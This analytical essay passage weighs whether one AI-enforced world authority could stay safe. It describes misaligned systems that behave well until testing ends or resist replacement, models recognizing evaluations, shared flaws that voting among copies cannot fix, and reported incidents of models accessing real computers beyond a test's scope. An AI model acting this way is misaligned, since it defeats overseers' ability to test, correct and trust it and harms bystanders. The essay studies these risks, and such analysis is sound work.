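The people who run a securing actor could also lose control of it to the AI systems that inspect laboratories, conduct surveillance and command robots. This could happen without anyone planting a secret loyalty in those systems, if their aims differ from their controllers' and they have enough power to act on those aims. A securing actor has to give its enforcement systems that power, so an exit that relies on AI enforcement works only if somebody has already solved the alignment problem for the most powerful systems in the world.

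The systems could be misaligned from the day they start enforcing, without anyone noticing, or they could start out aligned and change later.

### A flaw that nobody noticed

Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour they approve of, but different aims can produce that behaviour. A system that aims to protect people and a system that aims to keep its own position might both follow orders while people could easily switch them off, so testers who watched only their behaviour would see no difference.

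Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of July 15, separates "pervasive" misalignment, which appears across a wide range of situations, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in narrow ones. Testing should reveal the pervasive kind, and the company thinks its models are very unlikely to have a severe, undetected form of it. It is less confident about the context-dependent kind. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the distinction is very reassuring, because the narrow situation might be one in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it or has enough leverage to gain a lot.

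An enforcing system would be able to overpower every human institution from its first day. No earlier system will have had that power, so people could study how a system behaves with it only in simulations. Those simulations would be informative only if the system believed they were real or behaved the same way whether or not it did.

A system could also do great damage without intending any. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for focusing on deliberate harm and paying too little attention to harm that a model causes while pursuing another goal. For example, an enforcing system might cut off a whole region's electricity to stop one suspicious data centre, and then block officials from restoring the supply.

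### Aims that change later

An aligned system's aims might shift as it learns, and a securing actor could limit this by resetting it. Replacing the system with a better one is harder to do safely, because AI would probably do much of the designing and checking of the replacement. Anthropic considers the danger that a model could leave weaknesses in code that help later misaligned models, or tamper with its successors' training data. Mowshowitz relays AI researcher Nate Soares's point that a system with no bad intentions could also carelessly produce a misaligned successor.

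Suppose each replacement has a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody catches, and that a flawed generation never repairs itself. After 100 replacements, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 63%. Those 100 replacements take a century if the actor replaces its systems every year, and a thousand years if it replaces them every ten. On the ten-year schedule, the risk averages about 0.1% a year, the same as the failure rate d in the earlier example.

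A securing actor could reduce this danger by rarely or never replacing its systems. But if the original system was flawed, refusing to replace it would leave it in power.

### Why copies can't outvote a flaw they share

The resets and majority votes described in *AGI and Lock-in* remove random errors but not a flaw in the original AI system. Every copy has that flaw, so a vote among copies doesn't correct it, and each reset restores it.

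Let q be the chance that the original is flawed, and m the chance that random errors mislead the majority when the original is sound. Then:

chance of a wrong decision = q + (1 - q)m

If q is 1% and each copy also has a 1% chance of a random error, a single copy decides wrongly 1.99% of the time. A vote of three copies reduces this to 1.03%, and a vote of five to 1.001%. A vote of a million copies would still be wrong 1% of the time, because voting reduces only the effect of random errors.

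Random errors add to a securing actor's yearly hazard because every decision brings a new chance to fail. A flaw in the original is either present or absent when enforcement begins, so it belongs with b, the chance of bad values from the start. An institution with such a flaw could therefore be a catastrophe even if its yearly chance of drift were close to zero, and better stabilizing technology would make the flaw last longer.

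For systematic problems, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests looking for warning signs, such as lasting disagreements between copies, or doubts about the institution's principles that show up when people use tools to read a system's internal states. Disagreements could expose a flaw that appears only after certain experiences. If a flaw led every copy to the same wrong answer, only the tools could expose it, and the people using them would have to know what to look for.

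As another protection, the securing actor could build three systems separately and have them check one another. If their flaws were independent, a vote would work as well as it does for stored data. But systems trained on similar data with similar methods may end up with the same flaw. If there were a 0.5% chance that all three shared a flaw, voting could not bring the risk below 0.5%. An actor that had shut down all other advanced AI projects might also have nobody left to build a truly different system.

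### Who would notice?

Outsiders, or preparations to share material with them, have helped reveal several recent failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' computers during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth case only while collecting material to share with METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

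The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some of the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings in August, and Anthropic published its own investigation in October.

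Anthropic doesn't control the institute, but it has much more influence over METR's access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared this to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can rely on the state if the bank stops cooperating.

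A securing actor's inspectors would have no such support, and much of their information would come from the systems they were inspecting. Even if they found a flaw, they would still have to remove the systems that controlled the world's strongest forces. In a world of many actors, rivals' AI systems might help with both inspection and removal, provided they didn't collude.

Some safeguards might limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has found. Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a developer who has missed such a flaw must already be badly wrong about the model, so its protections probably rest on the same mistake. This seems right about protections that detect bad behaviour, but less so about physical limits, since a system that has no access to weapons can't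 fire them, whatever its aims. Such limits are harder to apply to an enforcing system, which needs access to a great deal.

### Would an end to the race make alignment easier?

Supporters of central control can reply that much of this danger comes from haste. A company that fears a rival may release a system after a few weeks of testing, but a secure actor could test one for decades. It could also use weaker systems than the technology allowed, keep people in charge of important decisions and introduce each replacement gradually. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that people could solve alignment with enough time and effort. They could observe a system in a huge number of simulated situations, including some designed to provoke dangerous behaviour, and perhaps learn to read its thoughts directly.

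This is a good argument about systems the actor builds after it has gained control. But if the actor used AI to gain control, those systems were developed during the race. If the first project to build AGI turned into a world government, as Forethought thinks possible, there might be very little time between building the decisive system and depending on it. The decades of careful testing would then start only after that system was already in power.

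The reply therefore depends on the early systems letting people test and replace them. An aligned system would allow this, and one with modest flaws might too. A system that aimed to stay in power would have a reason to resist, or to behave well until testing ended, so extra time helps least against the most dangerous flaws.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the systems that win control have a 20% chance of being seriously flawed, and that patient testing and replacement would fix 90% of such flaws. The risk would then fall to 2%. But if half of the flawed systems prevented their own replacement, it would fall only to 11%. Adding either risk to those in the earlier example raises the break-even horizon from 140 years to about 154 with the 2% risk, or about 218 with the 11% risk.

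The reply works much better if the actor gains control without powerful AI. States might agree to stop frontier development and enforce the agreement with human inspectors and controls on computer chips. The world authority could then study alignment for decades before handing any enforcement to AI. The agreement might be more likely to decay, since the authority would have to keep every country in it during that time by fairly ordinary means. But the authority would avoid relying entirely on an AI system built in a hurry.

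### How well can people check alignment now?

Developers and outside evaluators have begun to publish formal assessments of whether today's models are dangerously misaligned. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report rated the risk one step higher, as "low". According to Mowshowitz, the report's separate claims would have supported "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it was uncertain.

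Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

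The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low can't apply to a securing actor's AI. Today's models may be safe because they aren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but an enforcing system has to be capable enough to overpower anyone who tries to cause one. Its controllers would have to rely on safeguards and alignment instead, which METR found much less convincing.

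This protection may already be weakening. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the danger from AI that speeds up AI research, for which Anthropic provided extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to such research are becoming harder to measure.

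### Models that recognize a test

Behavioural tests are less informative when a model can recognize them. To examine this in Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an automated investigator study the model's internal states during audits and a second AI model score the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

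Suspecting a test might make a model more careful, or less careful because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. These figures therefore don't mean that the model would have behaved badly 43% of the time if it had thought the situation was real. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

In the four security incidents, Claude had been told that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. An AI system's false belief that it is in a test can be dangerous. An enforcing system that mistook a real emergency for an exercise might use force it would otherwise have withheld.

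Researchers also disagree about why newer models have done better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but drew different conclusions about why its successors behaved better. Either improved training or the models realizing that they were being evaluated could explain the same test results.

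Passing a safety test is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned system can recognize the test and behave well during it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerously misaligned, and that an aligned system always passes. If a misaligned system passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1%. If it recognizes the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. Repeating the test adds little if the system recognizes it every time. Mowshowitz similarly argues that test awareness undermines an alignment assessment most when the model really is dangerous.

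A long record of good behaviour is also very weak evidence of how a system would behave once it controlled every army, because none of its tests put it in that position. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times, but only in situations like those tested.

Today's evidence shows that a leading developer can miss serious incidents in its own records, and that a model's bad behaviour during a test can affect strangers. We can't use it to estimate how often an enforcing system would fail, because that system might have a different design and decades of testing behind it. Research on models' internal states offers some hope, since its methods can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested even when it doesn't say so. If these methods become reliable, a securing actor could check a system's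 aims without relying so heavily on its behaviour, but it would need them before handing over power.

### Could one decision destroy civilization?

Even a system with acceptable aims could make a disastrous decision, and under central control that decision might apply everywhere. This is the worry behind Hanson's argument that a world government whose moods keep shifting could commit suicide. If its mood changed monthly, it would have to get through 12 million months without a suicidal mood to last a million years. With many independent governments, one suicidal mood would be less likely to end everything.

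One reader of Hanson's blog estimated this risk by assuming that a world government would have the same suicide rate as an individual person, 13.42 per 100,000 each year. At that rate, the government would have a 98.67% chance of surviving a century but only a 26.1% chance of surviving 10,000 years. Adding this hazard to the earlier example would move the break-even horizon from 140 years to about 154, so the hazard would matter mainly over very long periods. But there is no particular reason to think a government's rate would resemble a person's.

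Other readers thought Hanson had exaggerated the danger. Political moods usually change gradually, and a new one may have to last through several years of elections before it controls a government. Most historical mass suicides happened when a community had lost a battle and preferred death to capture. A government without enemies would never face that situation. A world government might also reduce the number of people able to start a nuclear war, which *Singleton* lists as one of the main benefits of such a government.

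These objections are fairly strong against a human government, which would need many people to cooperate in destroying their own civilization, but weaker against a securing actor that relies on AI. One reader noted that killing everyone would take detailed monitoring and control, and that a world government would arm the forces it relied on to enforce its orders. A securing actor would have both the monitoring and the forces, and its AI systems could carry out a terrible decision without waiting for an election or persuading any soldiers. If those systems were all copies of one system, they might also all make the same mistake at the same time.

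Designers could require a long delay and approval from several separate bodies before any drastic action. But a securing actor has to act fast in an emergency, so it couldn't put every use of force through that process. The delay would protect people only if the enforcing systems obeyed it and recognized which actions were drastic.

Hanson has since said this kind of suicide is far from an immediate concern. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he argues that existing forms of government don't seem able to manage a whole world and probably wouldn't last long if they tried. He now worries more that a world government might be competent and have bad goals.

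## What if the securing actor lasts but has the wrong values?

A securing actor could avoid every failure described so far and still be a disaster if it had terrible values. Its reliability would then make things worse, because it might enforce those values for a million years.

### Cruelty, neglect and honest mistakes

The most familiar fear is a cruel ruler. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and, as 80,000 Hours notes, murdered about a quarter of its people. A world government that did the same would exceed Bostrom's 15% threshold for devastation within four years. A ruler with absolute power could also be cruel without an ideology, like the dictator in MacAskill's example who tortures enemies for entertainment.

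A ruler can also do enormous harm through neglect. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, this is a moral catastrophe, though few people who eat them are cruel. Future rulers may similarly harm digital minds, which their makers could design never to complain about servitude.

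Well-meaning people can also have the wrong values. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) considers what would have happened if developers had trained AI systems in the 1960s. The systems would have had worse moral defects than today's systems, and many people at the time would have seen no problem. If those systems had come to run the world, the views of that decade might never have changed.

Decent people have a motive to lock in their values, because leaving the future open risks letting fascists take over later. MacAskill thinks refusing to lock them in could even look morally reckless. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Elizabeth could reverse Mary's policy because Mary had no way to bind her successors. If Mary could have bound them, England might have stayed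 Catholic for good.

A moral mistake could become permanent even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die and people with better views replace them. MacAskill wonders whether morality advances the same way. If it does, moral progress could stop once parents and AI developers can choose the moral views of the people and machines that come after them.

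### Why a tyranny can be an existential catastrophe

Many writers count a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) includes anything that locks humanity into a bad set of futures. That could happen through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives in a form with little or no value.

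According to the EA Forum, Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Only some people want an enforced dystopia, and North Korea is arguably an example. In a desired dystopia, most people are content, perhaps because the regime designed them to be. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, but it continues anyway. A securing actor could produce one if its AI systems kept enforcing dead founders' rules that no living person agreed with.

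People who work on AI strategy often use a similarly broad definition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a stable, global authoritarian regime among the main catastrophes to avoid, along with war, misuse and loss of control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, even if it happens gradually.

Whether a tyranny that might still end counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how the term is defined. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. If a world dictator has a 5% chance of one day giving up power, humanity still has the potential for a good future but has lost most of that future's expected value. The dictator's rise would therefore be an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition, but perhaps not under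 the one based on potential.

80,000 Hours thinks a regime that really can last forever could be as bad as extinction or worse. But one commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a LessWrong post, thought almost nothing else was as bad as extinction, because people living under a tyrant might still escape to something better. This is a good argument about past tyrannies, but it is much weaker if the regime can prevent escape forever.

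MacAskill's view of extinction makes the comparison closer still. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilization eventually. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Together these estimates imply about a 75% chance that another civilization would take humanity's place. A tyranny that lasted and spread into space could keep those successors out.

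### Who wins absolute power?

A centralized exit needs only one actor with good values, but there are reasons to expect that actor's values to be worse than average. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are more likely to have sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic traits.

A modest difference in ambition could have a large effect on who takes power. If 2% of people have such traits strongly, and they are 20 times as likely as everyone else to seize absolute power, they will make up about 29% of those who seize it. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a dictator may be much less decent than the average person.

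This argument is strongest for an exit in which somebody takes power by force or trickery. A world authority created by treaty would choose its leaders in other ways, and the states negotiating it would have strong reasons to keep such people out. The authority would still have to keep them out at every later appointment.

An AI system might make a better ruler than a person who seized power. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers reward AI systems for being helpful and kind. AI systems also seem less likely than people to act from sadism or revenge.

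Davidson recognises that the average good behaviour of AI systems may be weak evidence of how one that takes over would behave, because a takeover means that some of its training has failed. He thinks the failure may be in its training to accept human control, in which case it could still have fairly good values. Some commenters disagreed. One argued that AI systems trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from the intended ones, and that an AI with unpredictable goals is much more likely than a human ruler to kill everybody. If people deliberately chose an AI system to be the securing actor, its willingness to take power would not be evidence that its training had failed, but they would still need to know that its values were good.

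### Nobody left to persuade

Absolute rulers may also be bad at discovering their mistakes. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people feel pressure to justify their views. A dictator would feel no such pressure and would never have to hear an opposing argument.

Pressure from other countries and from the victims themselves has done much to change moral beliefs. Britain pushed many countries to abolish slavery and the slave trade. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when, under pressure from the US federal government, its president announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Within countries, mistreated groups have won better treatment through protest, strikes and persuasion. A securing actor would have no foreign governments to answer to, and if machines did the work, a strike wouldn't hurt it.

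Such pressure doesn't always improve beliefs. Conquerors have used it to spread their religions, and a securing actor with good values would be safer without it. But removing the pressure protects whatever values the actor already has, so it helps only if they are good.

Superintelligent advisers could in principle replace critics, because they might reason about ethics better than any person. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most rulers would want this. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and they ask how to carry out their plans, not whether the plans rest on bad values.

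### Bargains between moral views

A world with many powerful people may do well even if most of them have mistaken values, because people who care about different things can make deals. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

The gains could be far larger in future. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, and a minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies people can reach, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could also pay everyone else to treat those minds well. These deals would rarely happen under an absolute ruler, because the ruler could take anything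 the minority owned.

Cooperation can also fund things that many people each care about a little. Suppose a million people each value a dollar spent on ending factory farming as much as a cent spent on themselves. None of them would give a dollar alone. But if they all agreed to give one, each would get what they regard as $10,000 worth of good for it. A single ruler with the same preferences would get only a cent's worth of good for each dollar, and so would keep the money. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively concludes that this is a reason to spread power relatively widely.

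Diversity has costs too. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people with different values can threaten one another as well as trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her what she wants. Some threats would probably be carried out, and even a few could cancel much of the good if suffering matters more than happiness.

A larger group is also more likely to include somebody willing to destroy everything. Suppose one person in 1,000 would work out what is most valuable and bargain for it, and one in 100,000 would destroy civilization if given enough power. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen group contains at least one helpful person and no destructive ones.

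| People who share power | Chance of at least one helper and no destroyer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.01% |

The best number depends entirely on these made-up rates. A group of like-minded colleagues would also offer much less variety than a random group of the same size. But the decline in the lower rows assumes that anyone who shares power can destroy civilization alone. A securing actor could prevent this by tightly controlling dangerous technology while letting millions of people own resources and bargain over the rest. So the loss of moral trade is a much weaker argument against central control of AI weapons and research than against giving one person control of everything.

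### Might an absolute ruler turn out well?

Security might improve a ruler's behaviour. Davidson notes that people often treat others badly because they gain from it, and someone who already has the world and very advanced technology has less to gain. Unlike Stalin, who had some reason to fear rivals, a ruler whom nobody could remove would have none.

Commenters on Davidson's post disagreed about what such a person would want. One thought that, beyond physical needs, people mostly want something from other people, so a ruler would at least keep others alive. Another replied that a ruler might want everyone to cower in fear, or might find AI companions more attractive and interesting than humans and replace humans with them. No person has ever held this much power, so there is no direct evidence for either view.

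Great wealth might also lead a ruler with the wrong values to do some good. People soon run out of ways to make themselves more comfortable, so a ruler with billions of times today's resources and even a weak wish to do good could end up spending most of those resources on doing good. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this argument seriously but find little evidence for it in how today's rich behave. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit; a vain ruler, for example, may always want more shrines.

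A more hopeful argument is that a ruler with enough time and good advice would work out what is right and do it. For this reason, a surprising number of draft readers of *Convergence and Compromise* believed that even a world dictatorship had a good chance of ending well. The essay's answer depends on whether any moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If they do, they may be so strange that a ruler who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there are no such facts, people who start from different values have little reason to end up agreeing.

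MacAskill and Moorhouse think people agree about a lot today partly because they have reflected so little. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

A dictator might also decide to give up power, as MacAskill accepts. But most of these hopeful arguments give stronger reasons to doubt that a ruler would be cruel than to doubt that they would be neglectful. A secure ruler has no need to purge rivals and may treat everyone they deal with well, but could still ignore the welfare of chickens or digital minds.

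### Decay and lock-in can't both be certain

These dangers are in tension with the earlier ones, because the events that remove bad regimes also remove good ones. Critics of central control often say that a good securing actor won't last and that a bad one will last forever. Both can happen, but if each kind has a 1% chance per year of losing power, each lasts 100 years on average.

The same problem arises for anyone who wants to improve the distant future. Tarsney observes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that bringing about a good state of the world makes a lasting difference only if that state would persist and its opposite would have persisted too. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains that outside events can erase this difference either by ending the good state (negative events) or by bringing it about anyway (positive events). A rebellion could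 be either type, depending on whom it overthrew.

Suppose a new securing actor has a 30% chance of having bad values. The table shows how its two main dangers over the next thousand years depend on how often regimes lose power.

| Chance of losing power each year | Average time in power | A bad regime rules for all 1,000 years | A good regime ends within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | under 0.01% | 70% |
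| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 11% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 27% | 7% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 30% | 0.7% |

A critic who adds the 70% from the top row to the 30% from the bottom row leaves no chance of the exit going well. Uncertainty about the rate doesn't justify adding them. Someone who thought the top and bottom rows equally likely should put the risk of a thousand-year tyranny at about 15% and the risk of losing a good regime at about 35%, which leaves a 50% chance of avoiding both.

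The earlier formula needs the same correction, because it counts any bad start as a permanent catastrophe. Critics who use the history of empires to argue that a securing actor has a 0.34% chance of failing each year should accept that a tyranny would also last about 300 years on average. Three centuries of tyranny would still be dreadful, and a regime like the Khmer Rouge could do irreparable damage in far less time. But the world could often recover from 300 years of neglect or a mistaken moral view.

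Whether a securing actor should be durable depends on how likely it is to have bad values and how bad losing a good regime would be compared with being stuck with a bad one. If the chance of bad values is 30%, extra durability does more good than harm only if losing a good regime is at least 43% as bad (0.3 divided by 0.7). If the chance is 10%, the figure falls to 11%. People who think the world could usually recover from a regime's decay should want a very trustworthy actor before they make it permanent.

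### Are good regimes more durable?

One way to avoid this problem is to deny that good and bad regimes are equally durable. Suppose each kind always gives way to the other, and good ones last 1,000 years on average and bad ones 100. The world would then spend about 91% of its time under good regimes. If the lifespans were swapped, it would spend about 91% under bad ones, and the critic would be right to fear both the decay of good regimes and the lock-in of bad ones.

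History gives some support to the optimistic version. The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and the Soviet Union and China both became milder after their dictators died. Armstrong's *Singleton* lists these two cases of improvement from the inside along with the fall of Robespierre in revolutionary France, and notes that Britain and the United States became more democratic during the nineteenth century. The research institute V-Dem classes every country before 1849 as autocratic. It now classes 91, just over half, as democratic, though the world has become slightly less democratic over the past 20 years.

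But there are counterexamples, such as the Nazi and Fascist takeovers of democracies. The forces behind the good examples also may not last. Armstrong asks whether Britain would have become more democratic without revolutionary France nearby. He suggests studying isolated societies, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but knows of no large, modern democracy cut off from the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that liberal values may have spread because societies that held them did better economically. If so, that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value.

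AI could even make bad regimes last longer than good ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that developments that concentrate power can also help rulers lock in their views. Besides resetting its AI workers to a loyal version, a regime could use AI to search vast amounts of data for dissenters. Tyrants would use such methods without hesitation. A decent government might refuse them so that later generations could overrule it, and would then be easier to overthrow. This is probably the critic's best argument for fearing both dangers at once, but the critic has to argue for it rather than rely on the history of past regimes.

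### Stability that allows endorsed changes

A securing actor could instead resist coups, hacking and secret tampering but allow its values to change through a fair vote or careful moral reflection. MacAskill's account of lasting values includes values that come with a method for revising them. The founders then fix that method, and later generations can use it to correct the founders' mistakes.

Decay and lock-in would no longer be linked if people repaired bad rules faster than they damaged good ones. If voters took 100 years on average to fix a bad rule and 1,000 years to spoil a good one, the rule would be good about 91% of the time, however firmly the actor resisted coups.

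It is hard to decide which changes count as endorsed, because a regime that designed its citizens to love it would win every vote. Even without such design, a regime could shape what people believe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that people's beliefs might come to depend almost entirely on which AI systems they talk to most. Whoever controlled those systems could then hold honest elections and never lose one. The actor would therefore have to protect how people form opinions as well as how they vote, but rulers can easily abuse the power to do that.

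No voting rule is neutral either. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly, and that people may vote to show loyalty to their group rather than for what they think is right. Chickens can't vote, and a digital mind might get a vote only if people had already decided that it mattered. Reflection has similar problems, because people's conclusions can depend on their starting views and which arguments they hear.

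Voters could also decide to stop enforcing the ban on dangerous AI, which would end the exit. To prevent this, the founders might put a small core beyond any vote, such as the ban itself and the right to hold the next election. This is probably the most attractive version of a lasting securing actor, but the core has to stay small. MacAskill warns that a world that began by committing to a few minimal moral norms could drift into a much more thorough lock-in.

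### How good is good enough?

All these estimates depend on what counts as bad values. Armstrong proposes a deliberately low standard that accepts a world government if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today. The vast majority of people would prefer a democratic world government to a despotic one, even though they disagree deeply about the ideal society. A low standard therefore lets them discuss how likely tyranny is without first settling those disagreements.

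Armstrong also thinks a higher standard would make the question harder to answer. Someone who wants a libertarian or socialist paradise has to estimate the chance of getting it and the chance that it would really be a paradise, and the people most enthusiastic about the idea are the least reliable judges of whether it would be one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse set a much higher standard. *No easy eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the value that is possible, and that many futures that look wonderful fall far short. It defines the best future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other.

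*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* tests this view on a "common-sense utopia", in which bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, animals hardly suffer and people choose freely among many cultures. Most people would prefer a guarantee of this future to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. The essay argues that this preference is mistaken, partly because a society can seem good to its members while committing a moral catastrophe, as ours may be doing now.

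By Armstrong's standard, a world government like today's Denmark would be a success, even with factory farms. By the demanding standard, it would probably be a failure, as would almost any other securing actor. In the earlier example, raising the chance of bad values from 10% to 90% lengthens the break-even horizon from 140 years to about 1,600.

But distributed management would probably fail to meet the demanding standard too, and, as with entry risk, only the difference between the two options' chances should count. If both had a 10% chance of meeting it, the break-even horizon would be just 70 years. If the exit had a 5% chance and distributed management 10%, the horizon would be about 530 years. The demanding standard therefore counts against an exit only to the extent that central control makes an excellent future less likely, for example by preventing moral trade or ending debate.

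Armstrong defends the low standard partly by assuming that a democratic world government would be transitional, lasting only until AI or other radical technologies change everything, so its shortcomings wouldn't matter much in the long run. That assumption fits a centralized exit poorly, because the securing actor is supposed to last. A developed democracy of 1960 would have met the equivalent standard for its time, but making it permanent would have preserved that decade's moral mistakes. Anyone who expects the actor to last should ask for a government that is at least as good as today's democracies and that its citizens can still change.

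## Would distributed management do better on the same tests?

A world of many actors can fail in the same four ways as a single actor in charge. Governments can stop enforcing their own safety rules, plotters can capture them, their AI systems can turn on them, and bad values can win out everywhere. But when one of many actors fails, the others may be able to contain the damage. That depends on how fast the danger spreads and how similar the actors are.

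### The case for many actors

Naam argues mainly from history. Plural societies have proved resilient and have done the most for people's freedom and welfare, and technologies such as the printing press and the internet improved life overall despite accidents and misuse. He expects the same of widely available AI. He thinks anyone who prefers a singleton must produce extremely strong evidence, because the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. A reader replied that diversity isn't automatically good, asking people to imagine a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

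History is better evidence about the risk of tyranny than about the risk from AI. Concentrated power has often led to tyranny, but hardly any past technology could have killed everyone. A good record with printing presses and phones is therefore weak evidence about a technology that might.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a more detailed proposal called defensive acceleration, which aims to speed up technologies that protect people, such as fortifications and vaccines. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) describes him as rejecting a slowdown of AI, but a year later he favoured one, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

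Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, tests the idea against a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 takes control of the world and kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in people's buildings.

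He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, instant warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He doesn't expect humans to win cleanly, but a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position.

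Buterin says these defences would work only under three conditions. First, local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. Second, that AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. Third, it must not control what people read so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He is optimistic about the second condition, because software developers with good bug-finding AI could find the serious flaws before releasing their code. For the third, he wants people to have AI systems that run on their own devices and act in their interests.

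His slogan is to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. A powerful AI could take over a central system for hunting wolves and use it to attack. He particularly worries about building one dominant AI and trusting that it is aligned, because this removes the countermeasures people would need if it weren't.

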